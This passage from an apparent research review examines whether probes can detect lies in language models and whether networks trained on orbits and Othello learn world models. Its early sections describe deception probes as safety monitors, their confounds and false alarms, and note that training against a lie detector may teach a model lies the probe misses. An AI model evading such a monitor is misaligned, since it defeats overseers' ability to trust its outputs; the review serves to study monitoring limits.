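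In their first test, Von Klinski and colleagues paired each false answer with a prompt describing a character and each true answer with a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could have scored perfectly just by telling the two prompts apart. In their second test, they placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in the second test.

They also built three datasets that reverse a correlation a probe might rely on. In the first, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely. In the second, the model played a character with a false private belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed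 at least one of these tests.

The instruction test shows how a probe can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose 95% of the honest answers in the training data follow instructions, and 5% of the lies do. A probe that detects only whether an answer follows instructions would have an AUC of 0.95. In a dataset where every lie follows instructions and no honest answer does, the same probe would have an AUC of 0.

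Whether some of the other failures count as failures depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the user has asked it to play a flat-earther. A probe that doesn't classify the character's answer as a lie may be detecting whether the answer is sincere for the character, which other researchers might want. The definition suits a monitor meant to catch any false information better than one meant to catch attempts to mislead.

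Deception probes also raise false alarms. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested them on honest texts that resembled deception, and they often flagged harmless sarcasm and recited falsehoods. Deception may also not be a single thing that a probe can detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the scores of probes for different types of deception were positively correlated in some cases, negatively correlated in others, and hardly correlated in others still.

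Average scores can hide such failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama model. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous, while the rest followed an instruction to deceive. The detectors separated instructed deception from truth almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception.

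The overall AUC could hardly have revealed this. When both kinds of deception are compared with the same honest answers, the overall figure is an average weighted by the share w of instructed cases:

$$\text{AUC}=w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{instructed}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{spontaneous}}.$$

A detector that was perfect on instructed deception but guessed at random on spontaneous deception would score 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. The actual scores are almost the same as these. Yet spontaneous deception is what a safety monitor would most need to catch.

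### Does the model use what a truth probe finds?

*Decodability is Not Causality* compared the features that best matched this truth probe with those to which Gemma's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Of the 16,384 features at layer 20, only 22 were in the top 200 of both lists. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

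Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the direction clearly had some effect on behaviour, although the title could suggest that the probe found nothing the model used. The finding is only that we can't identify the features that produce this effect by how well they match the probe. A selection that also considered how strongly each feature was active did much better, flipping 17.6% of the answers with 16 features. These results come from one model and one layer.

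What the features do is less clear. Deleting the 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The paper interprets this imbalance as evidence that the features carry information about truth. However, the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so there were few "False" answers to change. The deletion changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The features might also just make the model more likely to output the word "True". Asking for "correct" or "incorrect" instead would help separate these explanations.

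Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention shows that a component matters, but several accounts of its function may predict the same effect. For example, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disturbs other circuits, so the immediate effect does not reliably show what the region does. Other parts of a language model can likewise compensate for a deleted component. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and testing predictions that rival accounts do not make.

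A mechanism found inside a model may not exist in the world, as with the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model. Hu and colleagues therefore treat such a mechanism only as a hypothesis to test with new data or experiments.

### When a monitor can do without a mechanism

If a probe reliably predicts deception, a developer can investigate the answers it flags without knowing whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A barometer is useful in the same way, although it does not cause rain. *Position* accepts that a feature may be useful for detection even if changing it does not change the model's behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

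This is a good defence as long as the monitored answers resemble the ones researchers tested the probe on. It fails when the kind of deception changes, as the results for spontaneous deception show. A change of format or role can also break the correlation that the probe relies on. The probe also needs retesting on a new layer or a new version of the model, because its direction may represent something different there.

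The requirement is stricter when lies are rare, just as it was for the face classifiers when groups were small. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a monitor that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will flag about 11 answers in every 1,000, of which about one is a lie. A person could check those 11, but if the monitor also flags sarcasm and role-play, there could be too many false alarms to check.

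Training a model against its monitor is riskier still. If training rewards answers that the probe classifies as honest, the model may learn to produce lies that the probe misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a lie detector in training, but the detector reads the activations of the original model. The model in training therefore can't lower the detector's score just by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write lies that the original model's activations don't reveal. A separate check with a probe on the trained model's own activations did not change the paper's conclusion about how much deception went undetected.

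The defence also doesn't cover attempts to fix a model. A developer who deletes a probe's direction to make a model honest relies on a causal claim. In the Gemma experiment, deleting the shared features lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%.

Knowing what existing probes respond to can help researchers train a better monitor. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts and added answers that conflicted with an instruction, so that the probe could not use obedience as a sign of truth. It separated true from false answers better than the eight earlier probes and passed all three confounder tests. It could still be relying on another correlate of truth that nobody has tested.

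## Neural networks trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion is an easier test case than human language because its mechanism, Newton's law of gravity, can be written in one line. Nobody can write down the full mechanism behind language, so it is hard to say what a language model would need to contain to have captured it. With orbits, researchers can simulate as many as they like, train a network to continue them, and check whether it has learned anything like Newton's law. Accurate forecasts alone would not show that it has, since Kepler's ellipses gave accurate positions without any law of force.

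Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran this experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' pull on one another. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. They divided each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins (one AU, or astronomical unit, is the Earth's average distance from the Sun), and trained the network to predict which bins the next position would fall into.

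The network's forecasts for new solar systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. R² compares a forecast's squared error with that of always guessing the orbit's average position, and a high value is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Vafa and colleagues' error figures imply that guessing no movement would already give an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing no movement one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

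### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned besides orbits, Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in the previous section, it retrains the whole network. The probe starts from a supposed world model, which assigns every input a state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researcher makes up a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state, fine-tunes the network on it (trains it a little further), and records its predictions for other inputs. Many functions fit a small dataset, so the predictions reveal the network's inductive bias. The researcher repeats this with many other datasets, starting from the original network each time.

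Vafa and colleagues also tried the method on a much simpler world, a walker on a line of five squares. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the square where the walker ends up. A network that extrapolates from the state should give the same prediction for two lists that end on the same square, whatever the dataset, and should often give different predictions for lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for a network with no information about the state.

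A transformer trained on such walks always proposed legal moves but scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes one move at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. One possible reason is that an LSTM has to carry the walker's position forward in its activations, while a transformer can use the whole list at every step to work out again whether the walker has reached an end.

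The states of planets vary continuously, so for orbits the probe measures how similar two predictions are:

$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on $D$, and the average runs over the datasets. A value near zero means the two inputs get almost the same prediction every time. Vafa and colleagues compared these values with an oracle's. The oracle is a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets. They used 100 datasets, each with 100 labelled points, and every label was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.

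The network's predictions were often close together for two orbits whose states had little in common, and far apart for two whose states nearly matched. If it had been extrapolating from the state, it would have given two orbits similar predictions whenever the oracle did.

### Five formulas for gravity

The force on a planet is a more familiar function of the state. For a planet of mass m₁ at a distance r from a star of mass m₂, Newton's law is

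$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2},$$

and the force points towards the star. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and asked it for the rest. The predicted arrows often had the wrong length or direction. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so the labels contained enough information.

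They then fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It tries many combinations of variables and operations, and prefers short formulas to long ones that fit only slightly better. If a network's predictions followed Newton's law, the search should find $m_1m_2/r^2$. It did so for the oracle in all five samples they tried. For the network, it found a different formula each time. Two of them were

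$$F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+1/m_1\right)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big).$$

According to the appendix of Vafa and colleagues' paper, the five samples they call galaxies are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but one fixed function can't follow five laws on five random samples of the same population. The disagreement between the formulas shows that the search found no stable one. This is good evidence that the network doesn't follow Newton's law, but it isn't evidence that the network follows five other laws.

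The second formula the search found is in effect a constant, so it is hardly a law. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the inner cosine is therefore always almost exactly 1, and the whole expression stays at about 0.54.

### Can an orbit reveal a planet's mass?

There is another problem with the formula test. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its mass:

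$$\frac{F}{m_1}=\frac{Gm_2}{r^2}.$$

A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the planet's mass changes the relative acceleration by at most 0.2%. It also makes the star wobble, but for a typical planet in the simulations the wobble would be less than a hundredth of the width of one bin. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000 across the simulations, so no network could determine from the positions alone whether a force should be 10,000 times larger.

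Vafa and colleagues knew that mass mattered, and added two labelled points from each test system to the training data. Since the masses are constant, one known force is enough to calculate all the others in that system. But the network did not receive these labels as inputs at prediction time. To benefit from them, it had to store something about each of 1,000 planets in its weights during fine-tuning and later match it to the right orbit. The oracle received the masses, so its success shows that the law can be recovered from the state but leaves open whether it can be recovered from the trajectories.

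The range of the forces may have made matters worse. Because the masses and distances vary so much, the largest forces are more than 100 million times the smallest, so a network trained to minimise squared error can get a few enormous forces right and predict roughly zero for most of the others.

Vafa and colleagues do not discuss these objections, which apply to the five formulas but not to the arrows for the solar system. They rescaled the solar-system forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The masses then cancel, and the size of the force is $(r_{\min}/r)^2$, where $r$ is the planet's distance from the Sun and $r_{\min}$ is the smallest value of that distance. For the Earth this never falls below 0.93, so an arrow of nearly constant length that always points at the Sun would have been almost right. The positions were therefore enough to determine the rescaled forces, but the network's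 predictions were still poor.

A further experiment in the appendix also avoids most of the problem. Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and measured positions from the pair's centre of mass. The heavier body then stays closer to the centre, so the two distances give the ratio of the masses. The size a and period T of the orbit give their sum:

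$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}=\frac{m_2}{m_1},\qquad G(m_1+m_2)=\frac{4\pi^2a^3}{T^2}.$$

The network again did badly on the inductive bias probe, and symbolic regression gave $F\propto m_1/e^r$. This formula correctly rises with one of the masses and falls with distance, but it falls much too fast. Between 1 and 10 AU it drops by a factor of about 8,000, while the true force drops by a factor of 100.

Some of these masses were also hard to recover. Weekly observations cover about ten years, and in that time gravity bends the path of a typical pair by only about three bins. The pairs observed every six months moved much further, so difficulty is a weaker explanation for the failure on those pairs.

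Vafa and colleagues also gave three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five simulated systems, with the true force at ten points in each. The researchers did not tell the chatbots that the numbers were forces. Most of the chatbots' estimates for the remaining points were poor, even though the ten examples meant they did not need to know the mass. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

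### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the network received positions. Positions are divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin starts as a random list of 768 numbers. The lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

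The network had learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's position from its list of numbers in Vafa and colleagues' trained network. The R² was about 0.86 for both axes. Over a range of 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they drew a circular orbit with the predicted positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

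Finer bins give more precise positions but make the map harder to learn. Liu and colleagues measured this on simple sine waves, with V bins and D training observations, and found

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less, but reducing the number of bins to 128 made the map much better.

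The network predicted positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so its later layers must recover locations in some form that a linear probe of the first layer misses. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a poor map a "deal breaker", arguing that a network that can't compute distances can't compute gravity. Still, the poor map may well explain part of the failure on the inductive bias probe, which required the network to learn a weighted sum of positions, velocities and masses from 100 examples. That is much harder if what the network learns about one bin does not carry over to the next.

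The obvious remedy is to give the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network's predictions become its next inputs, until the predicted orbit has the planet falling into the sun or flying off. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

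### An ellipse or a force

Liu and colleagues then varied the context, the number of past positions the network receives. They simulated single planets around a fixed sun and used linear probes to look for quantities that describe the whole ellipse (its length, its width and an arrow towards the point closest to the sun) and for the force at the present moment. They report the best result from any layer.

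| Past positions | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the network given 100 past positions Keplerian and the one given two Newtonian. On their account, the Keplerian network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, while the Newtonian network computes the force and works out the next step. The Keplerian network predicts better over long horizons, which they attribute to its greater resistance to noise. An error in one of two positions throws off the estimated velocity, but errors in 100 positions largely average out. As in Shmueli's regressions, the model that supposedly lacks the mechanism is the better predictor.

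For a single planet, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are equivalent. Newton's law implies that the planet follows an ellipse at the speeds Kepler described, and those ellipses and speeds imply an inverse-square force. The orbits therefore can't be used to distinguish the two descriptions, just as astronomers couldn't use the planets' positions to choose between Copernicus and Tycho. The case for two different mechanisms depends on the probes.

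How much does the value of 0.999 show? If h is the time between observations, the acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{x_{\text{next}}-2x_{\text{now}}+x_{\text{previous}}}{h^2}.$$

Two of these positions are the network's inputs and the third is its output. If some layer contains all three, a linear probe can calculate the planet's acceleration from them by simple arithmetic, and the acceleration gives the force if the planet's mass is fixed. A network could then seem to represent force only because it received two positions and predicted the third. Liu and colleagues do not consider this possibility.

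However, the arithmetic can't explain everything, because the time step is too long (h = 0.2, in units where the sun's pull at a distance of 1 equals 1). The table compares the true acceleration with the arithmetic estimate at the planet's closest approach, for orbits within the simulated range (an eccentricity of 0 means a circle).

| Size of orbit | Eccentricity | True acceleration | Estimate from three positions |
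|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 19 |

On the last orbit, a planet goes around the sun in about 11 steps and makes its closest pass within one of them. R² depends on squared errors, so the strongest forces count most, and the estimate gets these badly wrong. This arithmetic alone therefore can't produce an R² of 0.999, at least if such orbits were well represented in the test.

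A linear probe might also score well even if the network doesn't use the force. Every planet in these simulations orbits the same sun, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. The probe might therefore be able to reconstruct the force from any layer that computes enough different nonlinear functions of that position. Liu and colleagues don't report testing an untrained network, which would be a good control because random layers can make information easier to extract, as Alain and Bengio found with digits.

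The smaller network also has enough information to compute the ellipse, because two positions and the time between them nearly determine the whole orbit if the sun's mass is known. Each network could therefore compute both quantities from its input, and the probes show only which is easier to read from its activations.

Liu and colleagues did not change the activations and measure the effect on the network's predictions, which would directly test whether it uses the force. If the small network computes the next step from the force, changing the decoded force by one unit should move the predicted position by roughly h², or 0.04, when the planet is far from the sun. Another test would be to give a planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to all 100 past positions should mispredict the planet's path until most of the positions from before the push have dropped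 out of its context.

A context of two positions would also not be enough for Vafa and colleagues' original network. Their stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so two planets with the same two past positions could have accelerations that differ by a factor of ten. It takes at least three positions to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would generalise to situations far from its training data, but a network trained only on orbits around one sun cannot learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

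### Reading the force without retraining

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) explain Vafa and colleagues' results differently. They argue that the original network represented the force and that fine-tuning destroyed this representation. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried to predict the force in several ways, on 50 test sets that differed from the training data.

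| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning greatly changed the activations in the deeper layers and weakened their correlation with the planet's speed and its distance from the star. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true values, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

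The comparison was not quite even, because the fine-tuning data contained only stars of one solar mass, while the probe's training data seem to have covered the same wide range as the original simulations. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times the one Vafa and colleagues found to work best, which would make fine-tuning erase more of what the model had already learned.

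Even so, the two results are compatible. Vafa and colleagues asked what the network learns from a few new examples, and Internò and colleagues asked what can be read from it before that further training. A network may contain information about the force and still fail to use it when learning from new examples. In that case, Vafa and colleagues are right about how the network extrapolates, but their test can't show that the information was missing.

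Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction, by making a network appear to have already learned something it had not. In a simulation of exploding stars, a linear probe found little information about the gas's internal energy in networks that predicted the explosion badly (the best correlation was about 0.2). Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had probably learned about the energy during fine-tuning, much as a large probe can memorise random labels.

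Internò and colleagues also say that they recovered the inverse-square law by applying symbolic regression to their probe's output. This is much weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.91. Of the three formulas they list, the one they prefer contains $0.1/r^2$ but adds a sine term that they describe as noise. In another, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, the force grows with distance. The star's mass appears only in the noise term, and the planet's mass appears in none of the three.

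Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, cast doubt on whether a linear probe can generally read gravity from such networks. They trained several transformers of about the same size to predict orbits, then fitted linear probes for acceleration to four of them without changing the networks. The probes did barely better than always predicting zero, with squared errors about 99% as large. However, this is not a direct replication, because they used 100,000 simulated systems instead of 10 million and the four networks predicted changes in position relative to the star.

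Christou and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test, with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Their plain network averaged 0.34 over 16 orbits. These orbits were around a star of one solar mass, about 100 times heavier than any in the network's training data, so the network had to extrapolate considerably.

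Even a score of 0.34 may not mean that the network has learned anything about gravity. On one elongated orbit, Christou and colleagues replaced another network's predictions with a single fixed direction, and the score rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39. A planet moves slowly when it is far from its star, so it spends most of its time on that side of the orbit, where the force points in roughly the same direction. Over complete orbits, the best fixed direction has an average score exactly equal to the orbit's eccentricity, which was 0.45 here.

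Networks with more accurate forecasts did not reliably predict forces more accurately. One of Christou and colleagues' networks had an extra component that calculated how the bodies move relative to one another. This network had the lowest forecasting error of the six main versions, 0.06 squared AU against 1.08 for the plain network, but its average score for the direction of the force was only 0.25. The network with the best direction score, 0.54, had more than twice as much forecasting error as the network with the extra component. The force scores come from one training run per version and vary widely between orbits, so this ranking could easily change.

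## Board positions inside networks trained on Othello

Decoding the force from an orbit network does not show whether the network uses it. Researchers have tested for use directly in networks trained on the board game Othello. They changed the board position that a network seemed to represent and checked whether its predicted moves changed to match.

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

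Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million games in which both players picked legal moves at random. Each move is a symbol, such as C4, for one of the 60 playable squares (the four centre squares are occupied from the start). The network isn't given the rules or a board, so it has to learn even which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and left out every training game that began with it, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

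### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. With a small neural network as the probe, the error fell to 1.7% for the trained network but stayed at about 25% for the random one. A probe this flexible might itself have computed part of the board, a concern that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

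*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this worry by changing the labels. It marked a disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for one trained on black and white.

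To see why the labels matter so much, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = m \times s.$$

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, and if m and s are unrelated and evenly split, their product, which gives the colour, has no correlation with either. A network can therefore represent both m and s while a linear probe for colour does no better than guessing. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

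Some of the board is easy to guess without working out which discs have changed colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple predictors on a record of who had played each square and how long ago, and they were right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its success is no evidence that the network tracks the board. In Garg's sample, 46% of squares were empty, and a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 73%. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the simple predictors and perfect accuracy.

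### Changing the board

A probe could score perfectly even if the board it reads has no effect on the network's output, like the unused number M in Su and Zhang's classifier. Li and colleagues therefore took games in progress, picked a disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as a different colour. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they counted the illegal squares among the network's top N predictions and the legal squares missing from them.

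Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
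| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because an illegal square in the top N always takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network made a mistake in at most 6% of cases.

If the decoded board were unused, the predictions would still have matched the original board and the errors would have stayed near 2.7. Random damage to the activations could also have changed the predictions, but it would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular other board. The boards that cannot occur in play strengthen the case, because the network can't have memorized which moves are legal on them. These results are good evidence, of a kind no probe score could provide, for the model claim that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on a represented board.

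The edits are less informative about how the network stores the board. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably, perhaps because later layers can recover the old board from activations that a smaller edit leaves unchanged. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on one game worked nearly as well for editing the other game's board as that game's own probes, so the network apparently uses one kind of board representation for both games. But the probe directions for ordinary Othello and this variant had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses.

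Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that the models learned very similar board features. The features are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but their similarity alone does not show that the models use them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, decoded from Othello-GPT's activations whether a move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks. They leave causal tests to future work, so their result shows only that the activations contain this information.

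### Many local rules

An ordinary Othello program would keep one board and update it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that worked this way would need about one layer per move, up to 60, but Othello-GPT has eight.

OthelloGPT seems to rely on many small rules to work out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is only a good guess, because B4 and C4 both change colour only if both belong to the other player and the player who moved has another disc further along the row. Since the network's final representation of the board is nearly always right, other parts of the network must correct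 the exceptions.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs which makes a square legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that pattern was present, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same square legal.

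So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but the network could usually still assign the move a fair probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms. They also cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not reduce to such rules.

These results are evidence against a single compact procedure for playing legally, but not against a represented board. The decision trees take the state of the squares as their input, so the rules in the later layers describe how the network might get from the board to the legal moves. Some predictions may bypass the full board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut could work well. But editing the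 represented board in such positions changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network probably combines the board with a shortcut.

### New tasks about the same board

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello to see whether a network's guesses depended on the board. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled positions at a time. As with the walker on a line, one score measures whether a network treats identical states alike and the other measures whether it tells different states apart. They compared networks pretrained on Othello with networks that started from random weights.

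The last column is the sum of the two scores minus 1. A network that always gives the same answer, or answers at random, gets 0 on this measure.

| Network (random start → pretrained) | Same board treated alike | Different boards told apart | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 0.55 → 0.33 |
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 0.12 → 0.17 |
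| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 0.23 → 0.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 0.36 → 0.35 |

Although the transformer had learned to play legally, pretraining did not help it treat identical boards alike and made it worse at telling different boards apart. The other four networks, which all process one move at a time, became much more consistent about identical boards after pretraining, and three of them improved on the combined measure.

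The second score may also penalise networks for representing the board square by square, which is useful. Because the labels are random, an ideal learner would treat two boards that differ by a single disc as unrelated, but a network with this kind of representation would tend to give them similar answers. This could partly explain the drop from 0.843 to 0.624.

The choice of positions is also narrow. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all reorder the same ten moves, so that networks couldn't succeed just by noticing that two lists contain the same moves. But they also included the first one to nine moves of each opening, and any two of these shorter lists with different moves lead to different boards. A network with random weights might therefore do fairly well just by registering which squares the players have used.

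### Wrong boards with the right moves

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba network to output the whole board. Many of the boards it produced contained errors, but the legal moves on these boards were often exactly those on the true board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find the legal next moves.

Next-move prediction rewards no more than this. If K moves are legal and equally likely, the network's average loss is

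$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{legal } a}\log p(a),$$

where p(a) is the probability it gives to move a. The loss is lowest when every legal move gets a probability of 1/K. The board enters this formula only through the list of legal moves, so if a disc's colour makes no difference to that list, getting the colour wrong costs nothing at that step. The disc may matter later, but a transformer can work out its colour then.

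Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example of accurate prediction without any information about the board. In a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random predicts a valid move in more than 99% of positions. They also prove that a network whose predictions are exactly right in every position could generate all the valid games and no others, but predictions that are right in almost every position guarantee much less.

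The loss only sets a minimum for what the network must learn. Othello-GPT's activations encode nearly the whole board, perhaps because in random games almost any disc can soon affect a legal move, and tracking them all is simpler.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether their networks grouped boards by legal moves when learning new tasks. All five pretrained networks produced more similar outputs for two different boards when the boards had the same legal moves. This fits grouping by legal moves, but boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain the similar outputs. Comparing only pairs of boards that differ in the same number of discs would help separate the two explanations.

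### Do the findings conflict?

The editing experiments and the inductive bias probe mostly answer different questions. Li and Nanda and their colleagues asked whether a fixed network uses a board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on the board when further training adapts its weights to a new task. A network could use the board to predict moves but not rely on it in learning the new task, because its activations also contain the order of the moves and many other details, and 100 random labels do little to favor the board over these. Internò and colleagues' orbit results, in which a probe could read the force but fine-tuning failed to recover it, allow a similar interpretation.

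The findings conflict with the broader claim that a network that learns to predict legal moves thereby acquires a representation of the board it can reuse for any purpose. But Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks, which may have been weaker than Othello-GPT. They report in one place that about 90% of their networks' top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were, while Othello-GPT reaches 99.99%. Running both tests on the same network would be a much better comparison.

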